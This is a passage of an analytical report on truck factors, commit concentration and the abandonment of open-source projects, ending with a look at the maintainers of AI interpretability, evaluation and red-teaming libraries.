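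Most of these files came from tiny projects with a median of one contributor, which were unsuitable for studying truck factors. The researchers therefore moved to 24 of the most popular projects on GitHub and simulated the use of ChatGPT:

1. They chose a random 10% of each developer's files.
2. They took away 39% of the lines that the developer had added to those files, as if ChatGPT had written them.
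3. They recalculated everyone's degree of expertise, which depends partly on added lines, and then the truck factor.
4. They repeated this for 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the files.

Of the 120 resulting truck factors, 87 differed from the original, and 86 of those were lower. The median drop was two developers. The only increase was for React, a library for building web pages, which went from six to seven in one scenario. A truck factor can increase because taking credit from a file's leading developer can put another developer above the authorship threshold.

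Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less about code they copy than about code they write. They removed all credit for copied lines, so finding fewer experts follows from their assumptions. They did not test what any developer understood. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the formula, which uses the logarithm of added lines. Losing 39% of a large contribution lowers a developer's score by about 0.11, whether the contribution was 500 lines or 5,000, and the median drop in the simulation was 0.118.

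The starting values are another reason for caution. The tool gave the web framework Rails a truck factor of 455 before any adjustment, while Avelino's original algorithm had given it nine in 2015. Ten years of further work cannot plausibly explain the difference. The simulation changed little for projects with small truck factors. Vue, another library for building web pages, stayed at two in every scenario, and the monitoring tool Netdata stayed at three. Mastodon, a social network, fell from five to four.

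If developers often commit code they do not understand, the true truck factor is probably lower than the estimate. Wheeler rejects any attempt to correct for this by reweighting, arguing that every record of authorship is now compatible with full, partial or no understanding. But a record can still make some of these more likely than others. Someone who has directed an agent's work on a file for a year probably knows more about it than someone who has never opened it.

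Wheeler predicts that, among projects with a lot of AI-written code, those with a healthy truck factor but poor measured understanding should be slower to deal with unfamiliar failures, and that the truck factor should not predict which projects struggle. Testing this could settle the matter, but nobody can do so yet because there is no established way to measure how well a whole team understands a whole system. More hopefully, agents may help newcomers learn unfamiliar code. Losing an author would then do less damage than it used to, even if fewer people understood the code to begin with.

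### Two answers for the same 133 projects

Avelino and colleagues, who developed the standard algorithm, unintentionally provided a good test of its sensitivity. Between the July version of their preprint and the September revision, the share of the 133 GitHub projects with a truck factor of one fell from 46% to 34%. Both versions report the same numbers of developers, commits and files, collected on the same day in February, and use the same formula and threshold of 0.75. The only change they mention is the new treatment of shared files.

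| | July 2015 | September 2015 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with a truck factor of one | 61 | 45 | 45 |
| CodeMirror (text editor) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Django (web framework) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| three.js (3D graphics) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Homebrew with recipes | 159 | 250 | 250 |
| Homebrew without recipes | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A comparison of the full lists shows that the September revision raised the truck factor of 63 of the 133 projects and lowered none, which fits that explanation. Sixteen projects rose from a truck factor of 1, fourteen of them to 2. Homebrew-Cask, with its recipes included, had the largest relative increase, from 1 to 56.

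The later changes were much smaller. The published paper describes a second condition for authorship, the minimum score of 3.293, which the preprints do not mention. Apart from excluding plug-ins, ASERG's final list differs from the September results for only four projects, whose truck factors each fell by one. The added condition is a likely cause, because it can only remove authors.

These revisions did not change the finding that most popular projects depend on very few people. The share with a truck factor of one or two was 74% in July and 65% in the published paper. Estimates for individual projects were much less stable, and whether a project scored one or two, the difference that matters most to a small library, often depended on how the program handled shared files. The abstract of the preprint's third version, from 2017, still gives the old figure of 46%.

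## Does a low truck factor predict that a project will be abandoned?

Projects with low truck factor estimates seem to lose their maintainers more often than others do, though the difference is modest. An estimate could therefore still be a useful warning even if it moves between one and two when a program changes. The main evidence comes from *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), which searched the histories of 1,932 popular GitHub projects for core departures, or cases in which all truck factor developers had stopped committing.

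The study started with the 500 most-starred GitHub projects in each of six programming languages (stars are GitHub's equivalent of "likes"). It excluded 677 that appeared to have lost their early history, 338 with less than two years of development, and 53 that were not software or carried a notice that nobody maintained them. It applied the standard algorithm to the rest, once for each year of a project's life.

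A developer counted as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. A project counted as recovered if a later calculation identified a new truck factor developer. Satis, a tool for distributing PHP code, had two truck factor developers in January 2016. One last committed in August 2015 and the other in December 2015, so the departure of the core developers is dated to December. By January 2017 a third person had become a truck factor developer, so Satis counted as recovered.

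The researchers chose the one-year rule after looking at how long truck factor developers pause between commits. Under a three-month rule, 62% of these developers would at some point have been counted as gone even though they later came back. The share is 41% under a six-month rule, 18% under a one-year rule and 5% under a two-year rule. Some of the departures in the study may therefore be long breaks.

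Core departures had happened in 315 projects (16%), and 128 of these projects (41%) had recovered from their latest one. A single new core developer was enough in 86% of the recoveries, and almost two thirds of the recoveries came within a year of the departure. Most departures (59%) happened in a project's first two years.

A project can lose all of its truck factor developers even when it has several. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, had 2,204 files and a truck factor of six. All six developers had joined in 2011, five had stopped contributing by May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. The non-profit organisation that had funded the project also became inactive on its website and social media accounts in 2014. The dates suggest that the six developers depended on the same support, although Avelino and colleagues did not establish why the developers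 left.

### Which projects recovered?

The projects that recovered were smaller and younger than the others when their core developers left. The table gives medians.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 32 | 47 |
| Commits before the departure | 384 | 694 |
| Files | 54 | 85 |
| Age | 3 years | 4 years |
| Commits after the departure | 505 | 126 |

The difference in age was moderate, and the differences in the number of developers, commits and files at the time of departure were small or negligible. Avelino and colleagues suggest that the older projects were either finished or unable to attract a successor. They read the introductory README files of the 187 projects that had not recovered, and only one described its project as feature-complete, so being finished explains little.

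The method may explain part of the pattern. It counts someone as a successor only once they are an author of enough files to join the truck factor developers, and the standard formula gives extra weight to creating a file. Overtaking a founder takes less work in a project with 54 files than in one with 85. Someone who keeps a large, old project running with occasional repairs may never count as a successor.

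The projects that "did not recover" still received a median of 126 commits after the departure, and a quarter of them received more than 289. Avelino and colleagues treat these as minor contributions that left the projects at risk, but a user who only needed a bug fixed might have noticed no difference. The 41% figure therefore probably understates how often some maintenance continued, especially since projects with the most recent departures had little time to recover.

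### The people who took over

Avelino and colleagues emailed 144 developers who had taken over a project, and 33 replied. Of the 30 who said whether they had thought the project was at risk before they took over, 18 said yes, five partly agreed and six said no. This is some evidence that projects are in real trouble when their core developers leave.

Seventeen of the 32 respondents, the largest group, were motivated by their own need for repairs or new features in software they used, often at work. Eleven wanted to contribute to open source, and only five mentioned keeping the project going. One of those five had been the only other contributor and believed that nobody else could do it.

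When asked what had helped, 12 of 29 respondents named friendly and active owners or members. Of the 27 who answered about barriers, seven lacked time, five had trouble getting access to the main repository, four had to avoid breaking other people's programs, and four had met no barriers. Access was a problem because the people who could grant it had left or stopped answering.

All of these respondents had succeeded, so the survey provides no direct evidence about people who tried to take over and failed. Lack of access probably stopped some of them, which would make it a more serious barrier than five answers out of 27 suggest.

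In 59% of the recoveries, at least one of the new core developers had contributed before the departure but had authored too few files to count towards the truck factor. Among projects with a truck factor of one, those with several such contributors are therefore in a better position than those with only one developer.

### How much does the number tell us?

Avelino and colleagues report that 66% of core departures happened in projects with a truck factor of one, which made up 55% of the sample (57% elsewhere in the paper). They do not give departure rates, but these shares allow a rough estimate if the 66% also holds for the 315 affected projects.

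| Truck factor | Projects | Projects with a core departure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,063 | 208 | 20% |
| 2 or more | 869 | 107 | 12% |

With 57% in place of 55%, the rates are 19% and 13%.

More than half of these projects had a truck factor of one. They accounted for two thirds of the departures, compared with the 55% expected if the same number of projects had been chosen at random. Four out of five projects with a truck factor of one had no departure by the date of the study.

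Given one project that lost its core developers and one that did not, we could guess that the project with a truck factor of one is the one that lost them. If both or neither have a truck factor of one, we would guess at random. We would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if we always guessed at random.

Even this small advantage is uncertain, because the 55% describes the projects' latest versions, while the 66% uses each project's truck factor when its core developers left. Most departures happened in the first two years, when few people have had time to become authors. If most projects have a truck factor of one at that age, the departures were less unusual than they appear in the table.

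A high truck factor is a better predictor than a low one. Only two projects with a truck factor above four had a core departure: the Point Cloud Library and Logster, which had just 13 files and a truck factor of seven. But few projects have truck factors that high, and fewer than 6% of the sample had one above five.

Other researchers sometimes treat a low truck factor as a forecast. *Invisible Labor* (Lange, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 19 open-source contributors, cites the 57% and concludes that these projects could not function without significant changes if their main contributor left. But the 57% is an estimate of how many projects have authorship concentrated in one person. It doesn't show what happens when that person leaves, and the recovery rate in the paper that the estimate comes from suggests that many projects recover.

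### Two problems with the test

The definition of a core departure uses the truck factor, so the two would be related even if the truck factor were unrelated to a project's health. If a project has a truck factor of one, a single person leaving is a core departure, but a project with a truck factor of five has a core departure only when all five people have left.

If every truck factor developer had a 20% chance of leaving, independently of the others, one in five projects with a truck factor of one would have a core departure. The rate would be 4% (0.2 × 0.2) with a truck factor of two and 0.8% with three. The actual rate for projects with a truck factor of two or more was about 12%, at least three times the predicted rate. Developers probably tend to leave together, because they share an employer or lose interest at the same time. The algorithm also keeps crediting founders who have already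 left, so some projects with a truck factor of two had only one of those developers still working on them.

A fairer test would calculate a project's truck factor on one date and then check an outcome measured independently of it, such as whether the project was still fixing reported bugs two years later.

The second problem is that the one-year rule depends on somebody else continuing to commit. Suppose Ana is the only developer of a library and stops in March 2024. If nobody commits again, her last commit is also the project's last, so she never left under this rule. She would count as a core departure in March 2024 if a stranger corrected a spelling mistake in April 2025. The 315 therefore exclude the most complete kind of abandonment, in which the only developer stops and nobody else commits.

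Most of the missing cases probably had a truck factor of one, since one person's departure can end such a project. The true abandonment rate among projects with a truck factor of one could be well above 20%, and the gap between them and other projects could be wider than the table shows.

This matters a lot for research code because a student may write a library for a thesis, publish it and move on. If nobody else commits, the study's method would never record the student's departure. The study's filters would also have excluded many such projects, because they required at least two years of development and a large number of stars.

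### What happens to scientific software?

*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule that covers the cases the 2019 study missed. It counted a project as abandoned if it had received no commits for six months, which was true of 11,631 of the 18,244 scientific projects analyzed. Over a 15-year window, code written for a particular publication lasted 3.9 years on average, tools for one scientific field lasted 6.5, and general scientific infrastructure lasted 7.4.

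They then estimated how various characteristics related to the hazard, the rate at which active projects become inactive. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means a rate 20% lower, after adjusting for the other characteristics in the model.

- An increase of one in the logarithm of the number of core authors had a hazard ratio of 0.8. If the logarithm is the natural one, this means nearly three times as many core authors.
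- The same increase in the logarithm of the number of commits had a ratio of 0.7.
- Having a core author with a US government address had a ratio of 0.86.
- Having a core author with a university address had a ratio of 1.08, perhaps because students and postdocs move on.

The first result shows that projects with larger teams last longer, but not whether dividing the work more evenly helps a team of a given size. This is because a core author is defined as someone whose number of commits is above the project's 80th percentile, and about a fifth of contributors usually qualify. A project with 100 contributors would have around twenty core authors even if one person had made 90% of the commits.

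The six-month rule can also count a paused project as abandoned. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) applied different cut-offs to the same collection. The number of projects counted as abandoned at some point in their history fell from 18,030 with a one-month cut-off to 8,010 with a 36-month cut-off.

They also had students examine 750 projects that had shown new activity after being classified as abandoned. Where the students could tell who was doing the work after the pause, it was earlier contributors 2.7 times as often as new ones. Of 48 projects that a new contributor took over, only ten had a sustained recovery, which required more than 100 further commits and continuing activity. Another 28 recovered and then declined again. These projects were unusually visible, with a median of 170 stars, compared with nine for all abandoned projects in the collection.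 Finding one successor, as most of the recovered projects in the 2019 study did, may therefore keep a project active only for a while.

The same study shows why no measure of concentration could predict every case. For more than half of the projects that paused, the cause could not be identified from the repository. Of the 308 with an identifiable cause, 156 had paused after reaching a stable release or finishing a planned feature, 91 because maintainers had left or burned out, and 29 because the paper or thesis was complete. A truck factor is relevant mainly to the 91, and it measures how much damage a departure would do, not how likely one is.

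### Does concentration improve a forecast?

The largest recent attempt to predict abandonment, *Predicting Abandonment of Open Source Software Projects with An Integrated Feature Framework* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), uses a clearer definition. It counts a project as abandoned if its owners archived the repository, which makes it read-only, or described it as abandoned in the documentation. Half of the 115,466 GitHub repositories in the dataset meet this definition. It includes solo projects whose developers announced the end but misses those whose developers disappeared without saying so.

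Xu and colleagues trained a model to rank projects by how soon they would be abandoned. They scored it by the share of pairs of projects it ranked correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They began with simple counts, such as stars, commits and reported issues, then added other groups of signals.

| Signals in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple counts | 0.748 |
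| Counts and changes in how the project works, including concentration | 0.767 |
| Counts and maintainers' recent activity and response times | 0.778 |
| Counts and the influence of the project's users | 0.826 |
| All of them | 0.846 |

The group of signals that includes concentration improved the score by 0.019, the least of the three groups. Concentration is one of eight signals in that group, which also includes the share of bug fixes and recent drops in activity, so its own contribution could be even smaller. However, an analysis of the finished model ranked concentration among the three signals that most influenced its predictions. Both results can be true because a model can rely heavily on a signal that mostly duplicates information in the others. Xu and colleagues did not report how the model performs with only concentration removed.

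Their measure is also quite different from a truck factor. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated from everything users did in the project over the past six months. A project gets the best possible score, 1, if everyone was equally active, but also if only one person did anything, because there is nobody to be unequal to. The measure can therefore give its best score to the kind of project that a truck factor should identify as fragile.

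Forecasts of abandonment can do fairly well without using the truck factor. *MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) scored 11,047 packages from Debian, a version of Linux, on recent commits, how quickly maintainers dealt with proposed changes, and popularity. Given one actively maintained package and one in decline, the score ranked them correctly about 78% of the time. *MALTA* nevertheless calls a low truck factor a "significant predictor" of abandonment. The three papers it cites as confirmation are about how to estimate truck factors or where to set their thresholds, which is not evidence that the estimates predict abandonment.

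Xu and colleagues also tried a version of their model on 278 projects that supply code to openEuler, another version of Linux. The model used data up to July 2018 to predict which projects would be abandoned within six months. Seven were, and it identified three of them with no false alarms. Most of the other four ended abruptly or with no clear warning. A truck factor might be more useful in such cases because it does not depend on a visible decline, but the researchers did not test whether it would have distinguished those four projects from the 271 that continued.

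## What have studies of fairness and robustness tools found?

The abandonment studies described so far cover general and scientific software, but two teams have studied tools closer to AI safety libraries. Fairness tools measure whether a machine-learning model treats groups of people differently, and some also try to correct the difference. Robustness tools test whether a model still works when its inputs change, often because an attacker has altered them. In both fields, most of the tools had stopped receiving regular commits. Neither team calculated a truck factor, a commit concentration or a DDS, though their data put some limits on what these numbers could be.

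### Fairness tools

For *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) started with a list of fairness tools from earlier work. They took search terms from the tools' GitHub descriptions, such as "bias mitigation", and from the code that loads them, such as "import fairlearn". They then searched GitHub for each term and added any new tools from the top ten results. The number of projects is 50 in the abstract but 61 or 62 in the rest of the paper.

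Researchers studying fairness tools used a method and data from *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020) to decide which projects were still maintained. They trained a program on 1,003 projects whose status was known, then used it to classify the fairness tools by 12 features measured over the past 24 months, including commits, contributors and reported issues. "Active" meant at least one commit in the past six months. "Inactive" usually meant that the maintainers had given up the project and little had happened for two years. A project whose last commit was a year ago fits neither description, but the program would still label it as one or the other.

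The result was 32.2% active, 62.7% inactive and 5.1% archived. These percentages fit a total of 59 projects (19, 37 and 3) better than any of the totals in the paper. Some of the labels are also probably wrong. *Identifying Unmaintained Projects in GitHub* (2018) reports that an earlier version of the method had a precision of 80% when checked with developers, so one in five of the projects flagged as unmaintained was still maintained. At that rate, about seven of the 37 fairness tools labeled inactive would still have had a maintainer.

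The abstract also reports that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within their first three years. Mim and colleagues measured each project's life from its first commit to its last, but they don't explain how they calculated the 53% from these lifespans. If it is a share of all the projects, it may be too low, because many active projects were only one to three years old and could still become inactive before turning three.

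The team measured engagement by counting stars, forks, pull requests and watchers (users who ask GitHub to notify them of changes). Company projects generally had the most engagement. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox merged 637 pull requests in 2022, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 had 838 forks.

Two other papers give almost the same share of active tools. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found that 32% of 62 tools had received a commit in the past year, and *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reports 20 out of 62. They appear to use the same list of tools, so they do not confirm the result independently. The agreement is also slightly odd, since more projects should normally count as active under a one-year rule than under a six-month rule.

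### Robustness tools

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) took 11 tools from a published comparison and searched GitHub for similar Python projects, using 43 terms based on those tools. The search found 334 candidates. After rejecting course assignments, loose scripts and code that only reproduced a single paper, they added the remaining 17 to the original 11, for a total of 28. They counted a tool as active if its main branch had received a commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and Microsoft had archived the other one, PromptBench.

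18% of the robustness tools were active, compared with 32% of the fairness tools, but much of this gap may come from different rules for counting a tool as active. Six of the inactive robustness tools had a commit in 2025, so under a one-year rule, up to 11 of the 28 robustness tools (39%) would have counted as active.

The team also estimated how long tools stay active, using a method that can include tools that are still active. Half became inactive within about 3.4 years of their first commit, and an estimated 30% were still active after five years. Elsewhere, the paper gives a median of 2.9 years and a five-year figure of 25.5%. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because only the higher one includes the 180-day wait after a tool's last commit.

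Many projects elsewhere on GitHub are short-lived. In *An Empirical Study on the Survival Rate of GitHub Projects*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot put a project's chance of surviving longer than five years at less than 50%.

### Popular but inactive

The robustness sample includes several well-known libraries for attacking machine-learning models. These are the six tools with the most stars:

| Tool | Stars | Stars gained in 2025 | Contributors | Last commit | Status |
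|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 221 | 108 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | 5,784 | 837 | 109 | 2025 | Active |
| TextAttack | 3,348 | 332 | 56 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 151 | 32 | 2024 | Inactive |
| PromptBench | 2,771 | 319 | 14 | 2024 | Archived |
| Torchattacks | 2,135 | 220 | 16 | 2023 | Inactive |

The sample also includes AutoAttack, AdverTorch, OpenAttack and Microsoft's Counterfit, all of which were inactive. It does not include the red-teaming libraries garak and PyRIT, perhaps because the search terms came from older tools with different descriptions.

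Inactive and archived tools had 81% of the stars in the sample, and ART had nearly all of the rest. The other four active tools had 413 stars between them. The extra time that old tools have had to collect stars doesn't fully explain this, because almost two thirds of the stars users gave in 2025 went to tools that were inactive or archived by January 2026.

An inactive tool may still work. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that a mature tool may need few changes, and they did not run the tools to see which still worked with current machine-learning software.

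### How much of the upkeep is compatibility work?

A tool can stop working even if its own code stays the same, because the libraries it depends on change. Owotogbe and colleagues looked for signs of this by searching the tools' issues and pull requests for nine terms. "Changelog" matched 530 records, "API" 320, "deprecation" 104 and "backward compatibility" 16. (An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another. Deprecation means marking a feature as one programmers should stop using, often because a later version will remove it.) They conclude from these results that maintenance effort centres on API, dependency and compatibility work.

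The counts don't support that conclusion, because the team searched only for terms of this kind. It did not count other work, such as fixing errors or adding new attacks, so the share of upkeep that goes to compatibility is unknown. A changelog can also list changes of any kind, and the same record can match several terms. The searches for "library update" and "API update" found nothing.

The records also don't show how much effort the work took. Half of the closed API records were open for less than five days, but the average was 54 days because a few stayed open for a very long time.

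Mim and colleagues ran a similar search on fairness tools and found 613 mentions of API updates and 285 of library updates. Their examples include Google's ML-fairness-gym moving to a newer version of TensorFlow. Compatibility work happens in both fields, but neither search can show how much of the maintainers' time it takes.

### What do the data imply about truck factors?

Both teams recorded each tool's total commits and the commits by its most active developer over 24 months. These two numbers would give the DDS for each tool, but the papers contain only group summaries.

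The five active robustness tools had a median of 144 commits, and their most active developers made a median of 67. At least three tools therefore had 144 or more commits, and at least three had a top developer with 67 or fewer. Because there are only five tools, at least one meets both conditions. Its top developer made no more than 47% of its commits, so its 50% count is at least two. By the same reasoning, at least one tool had a top developer who made about 47% or more of its commits.

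Active fairness tools had on average 512 more commits than inactive ones. The most active developers made only 113 of these additional commits and other people made the rest, though a few very large projects could account for the whole difference.

A truck factor also can't be higher than the number of people who have worked on the code. Three of the robustness tools have one contributor each, so their truck factor is one, and another six have between two and four contributors. Commit histories may undercount contributors, though. The citation for DEEPSEC, one of the three, lists seven people, but its repository has only five commits, all by one person. Some of the others listed may have written code that this person uploaded.

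A project with many contributors can still have a low truck factor. ART has had 109 contributors, but the Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page listed its "bus factor" as three in October 2026. That figure counts active maintainers with permission to merge changes, not people who understand the files, but it is probably closer than 109 to the number of people ART depends on.

The data also don't show that having more contributors keeps a tool active. Owotogbe and colleagues report a median of seven contributors for active tools and none for inactive ones. But they counted only people who contributed in the past 24 months, and inactive tools naturally have few of those. Over the tools' whole histories, the medians are seven for active tools and eight for inactive ones.

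The fairness study has a similar problem, because the program used the number of recent contributors to decide which tools were active.

Larger samples do show a link between team size and survival. In *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022), projects with more than 20 authors had about a 60% probability of surviving to the end of the study, against 20% for projects with small teams. Of the four robustness tools with more than 20 contributors, only ART was active. As with the scientific projects, these figures measure team size, not how evenly the team divides the work.

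### Do the findings apply to AI safety libraries?

Eighteen of the 28 robustness tools began in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only three are aimed at large language models. Garak, PyRIT and Inspect all appeared after ChatGPT. Development of some older tools may have stopped because researchers moved on to other problems. CleverHans gained 972 stars in 2019 but only 221 in 2025, and AdverTorch's annual gain fell from 392 to 57. Libraries for testing language models don't face that decline yet, but they have also had less time to be abandoned.

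PromptBench shows the risk of relying on this difference. This Microsoft tool for evaluating large language models gained 1,386 stars in 2023, its first year. Its last commit was in 2024, and Microsoft had archived it by January 2026.

The robustness tools' hosts resemble those of interpretability libraries more than those of other AI safety libraries. The list of robustness tools has 20 academic tools, seven industrial ones and one by an individual (the counts in the paper's text are 22, five and one). Twenty of the 28 have a research paper. Many interpretability libraries likewise began with a student or researcher who had a paper to write. Inspect belongs to a government institute, a type of host that neither study considers separately, while garak and PyRIT belong to large companies. Two of the seven industrial robustness tools were active, compared with three of the 20 academic ones,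 but these numbers are too small to show that company ownership helps keep a tool active.

Neither team measured who uses the tools, which may be the most important difference between these tools and evaluation libraries. AI companies and government institutes use evaluation libraries to support claims about their models, so they have a reason to keep the libraries working, and they have the staff to do it. By contrast, many of the practitioners who might use fairness tools don't know that the tools exist, according to earlier research that Mim, Zohra and colleagues cite.

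The inactivity rates are therefore probably too pessimistic for the main evaluation libraries. They are a better guide to interpretability tools and collections of attacks that a small academic team released with a paper. Popularity is weak evidence that any of these libraries is maintained. Of the nine robustness tools with more than 1,000 stars, only ART was still active.

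## What do the commit records of interpretability, evaluation and red-teaming libraries show?

Most of the robustness tools date from before ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to the libraries that safety researchers use now. Nine better-known libraries allow a more direct look, three for each kind of work:

- For interpretability, TransformerLens; nnsight, which gives researchers access to the internals of very large models; and SAELens, which trains sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal numbers into parts that are easier to interpret.
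- For evaluation, the Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-evaluation-harness), Inspect, and HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University.
- For red-teaming, garak, PyRIT and HarmBench, which the Center for AI Safety and university researchers built to compare methods of attack.

The commit figures in the table come from the ecosyste.ms pages for *pyrit*, *lm-eval* and *NVIDIA/garak*. The 50% count is again the smallest number of people who made at least half of the commits. An empty cell means the figure is missing, not zero.

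| Library | Host | Date of record | Commits | Committers | Top committer's share | 50% count | DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Its own GitHub organisation | | | | | | |
| SAELens | Decode Research | | | | | | |
| nnsight | NDIF team | | | | | | |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | September 2025 | 2,953 | 292 | 23% | at least 3 | 0.77 |
| The same, past year | | September 2025 | over 330 | over 100 | under 28% | at least 7 | over 0.72 |
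| HELM | Stanford University | | | | | | |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | | | | | | |
| garak | Nvidia | May 2025 | 1,287 | 28 | 74% | 1 | 0.26 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | about May 2025 | 608 | 75 | 27% | 3 | 0.73 |
| The same, past year | | about May 2025 | 442 | 66 | 23% | at least 3 | 0.77 |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety | | | | | | |

Some of the counts may be older than the records that contain them. The record for lm-evaluation-harness also includes an earlier count of 872 commits by 59 people. All the records date from 2025, and coding agents have spread since then. Anyone can update the counts or fill the gaps by downloading a repository and running `git shortlog -sn`, which lists each author's number of commits.

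These figures are commit counts, not degree-of-authorship estimates, which would require the history of every file. The two large sets of such estimates, covering 133 projects in 2015 and 1,932 in 2019, are older than all nine libraries. The ecosyste.ms records for PyRIT, garak and lm-evaluation-harness don't include a truck factor.

### The arithmetic for PyRIT

According to PyRIT's page, the most active account, rlundeen2, had made 164 of the 608 commits, or 27%. The DDS is therefore 1 − 0.27 = 0.73.

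For the 50% count, we start with the most active person and add the others in order until the total reaches half of 608, which is 304:

| Committer | Commits | Running total | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlundeen2 | 164 | 164 | 27% |
| Roman Lutz | 100 | 264 | 43% |
| Nina Chikanov | 45 | 309 | 51% |

The count is three. An 80% count needs 487 commits, and it takes ten people to get there.

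The next person on the list had made 44 commits, one fewer than Chikanov. Counting that person instead of Chikanov would also have brought the total past 304, so the count of three is fairly stable, but the third person could easily have been someone else.

Of the 75 committers, the 45 least active made only 48 commits in total, and 42 of those people made exactly one.

People who shaped the project can also rank low. Gary Lopez Munoz, listed first on the paper that introduced PyRIT, is probably the "Gary" in eleventh place with seven commits. He may have contributed ideas rather than code, or someone else may have uploaded code he wrote.

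### Two red-teaming tools from large companies

Garak and PyRIT have similar functions and both belong to large companies, but their commit records are very different. One person made 947 of garak's 1,287 commits, and 27 others made the rest. That person is almost certainly Leon Derczynski, since the repository was originally under his account, leondz. Nvidia's *Leon Derczynski* page describes him as the head of garak.

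Derczynski also seems to do much of the planning. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / garak issue stats*, from August 2025, lists 318 issues, of which he opened 262. Many developers use issues as to-do lists, so whoever took over would at least inherit a written list of his plans and known problems.

Part of the gap between the two tools may come from how their developers use Git. PyRIT had 608 commits around May 2025 and 890 merged pull requests about four months later. This suggests roughly one commit per merged pull request, as happens when a project squashes its commits. If Derczynski saves his work in small steps while other people's changes arrive as single commits, the commit count exaggerates his share. If three of his commits contained as much work as one of anyone else's, his 947 commits would equal 316 of theirs, his share would be 48%, and the 50% count would be two.

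Even that correction would leave garak far more dependent on one person than PyRIT is, probably because of how they started. Garak was one researcher's project before it moved to Nvidia, whereas PyRIT's paper has 20 authors, and the five most active committers all appear to be among them. The move protects garak against some losses, because Nvidia can give another employee access to the repository and pay them to work on it, but that employee would still lack Derczynski's knowledge of the code.

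More people have been contributing to garak recently. In the year to August 2025, 35 people opened 171 pull requests, of which 130 were merged. The 35 outnumber the 28 committers in the lifetime count, although some may have had their pull requests rejected.

Among the red-teaming libraries, a count would be most useful for HarmBench. It came out with a research paper, like most of the now-inactive robustness tools, and no company with a product team owns it.

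### Evaluation: hundreds of contributors, few regulars

The lm-evaluation-harness library has 292 committers, more than ten times as many as garak. The true number of committers is slightly lower, because ecosyste.ms does not merge every alias. For example, it lists Quentin Anthony and Quentin Gregory Anthony as two people with one commit each.

For the past year, the library has the highest 50% count in the table, at least seven, but its list of committers is less reassuring. Baber Abbasi made 92 commits and Hailey Schoelkopf made 39. Nobody else made more than nine, and most made one or two. The count is high because so many people contributed a little. If Abbasi and Schoelkopf both left, the count would rise, because the remaining commits would be spread more evenly.

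Many small contributions also create work for reviewers. In the year to September 2025, 247 people opened 782 pull requests for lm-evaluation-harness. At the end of that period 215 were still open, and the others had taken an average of 13 days to close. An automated security check in August 2025 found that 22 of 30 recent changes had an approving review, so a second person had looked at most of them. But the number of committers does not show how many people can review changes.

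Inspect's record has no commit counts, so pull requests serve as a substitute. But one pull request can contain many commits, and the totals include pull requests that the maintainers rejected. The table includes PyRIT to show how far the two measures can differ, and TransformerLens because it has no commit counts either.

| Library | Period | Pull requests | Top person's share | People who opened half |
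|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Lifetime to September 2025 | 1,613 | 41% | 2 |
| Inspect | Past year | 1,403 | 41% | 2 |
| TransformerLens | About four months to February 2025 | 77 | 43% | 2 |
| PyRIT | Lifetime to about September 2025 | 1,193 | 21% | 4 |

In PyRIT, it takes four people to account for half of the pull requests and three for half of the commits. The four opened 597 of the 1,193 pull requests, just over half.

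The figures for Inspect count two accounts as one person. According to ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* page, jjallaire opened 475 pull requests and jjallaire-aisi opened 180. Both accounts almost certainly belong to the same developer, who apparently has a separate account for work at the institute. Counting them separately would miss more than a quarter of that developer's pull requests and put the top share at 29% instead of 41%. Either way, it takes two people to reach half of all pull requests, because a second developer, dragonstyle, opened 345.

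These two developers opened 62% of Inspect's pull requests. The next most active person opened 75, or 5%, all of them in the past year. The library had nearly two million downloads a month and a new release about every four days, so losing both developers would quickly affect many users. The Python package index, from which people install Inspect, also listed two accounts as the library's maintainers.

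In the past year, the average pull request to Inspect took 21 hours to close and received 0.27 comments, compared with 1.47 comments for lm-evaluation-harness. People with direct access to the repository opened 71% of Inspect's pull requests, so they may have discussed the changes in meetings or private messages. An outsider who had to take over the project would find the code but relatively little public discussion of it.

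HELM is based at a university, so its commit record would be a useful comparison with those of the libraries maintained by EleutherAI's volunteers and the UK government's staff, particularly for studying the effect of students graduating.

### Interpretability: small teams that depend on each other

The table has no commit counts for the three interpretability libraries, but other records show who is responsible for them. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman started nnsight under his own GitHub account in October 2023. According to ecosyste.ms' *ndif-team/nnsight* page, it later moved to the account of the NDIF team, which runs a service that lets researchers study large models on shared computers. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* page shows that both nnsight and the team's server were still receiving commits in May 2026.

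*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) has 20 authors, but they may not all be able to maintain nnsight. The paper also covers the server, and some authors may have run experiments or supervised the work without writing any of the library.

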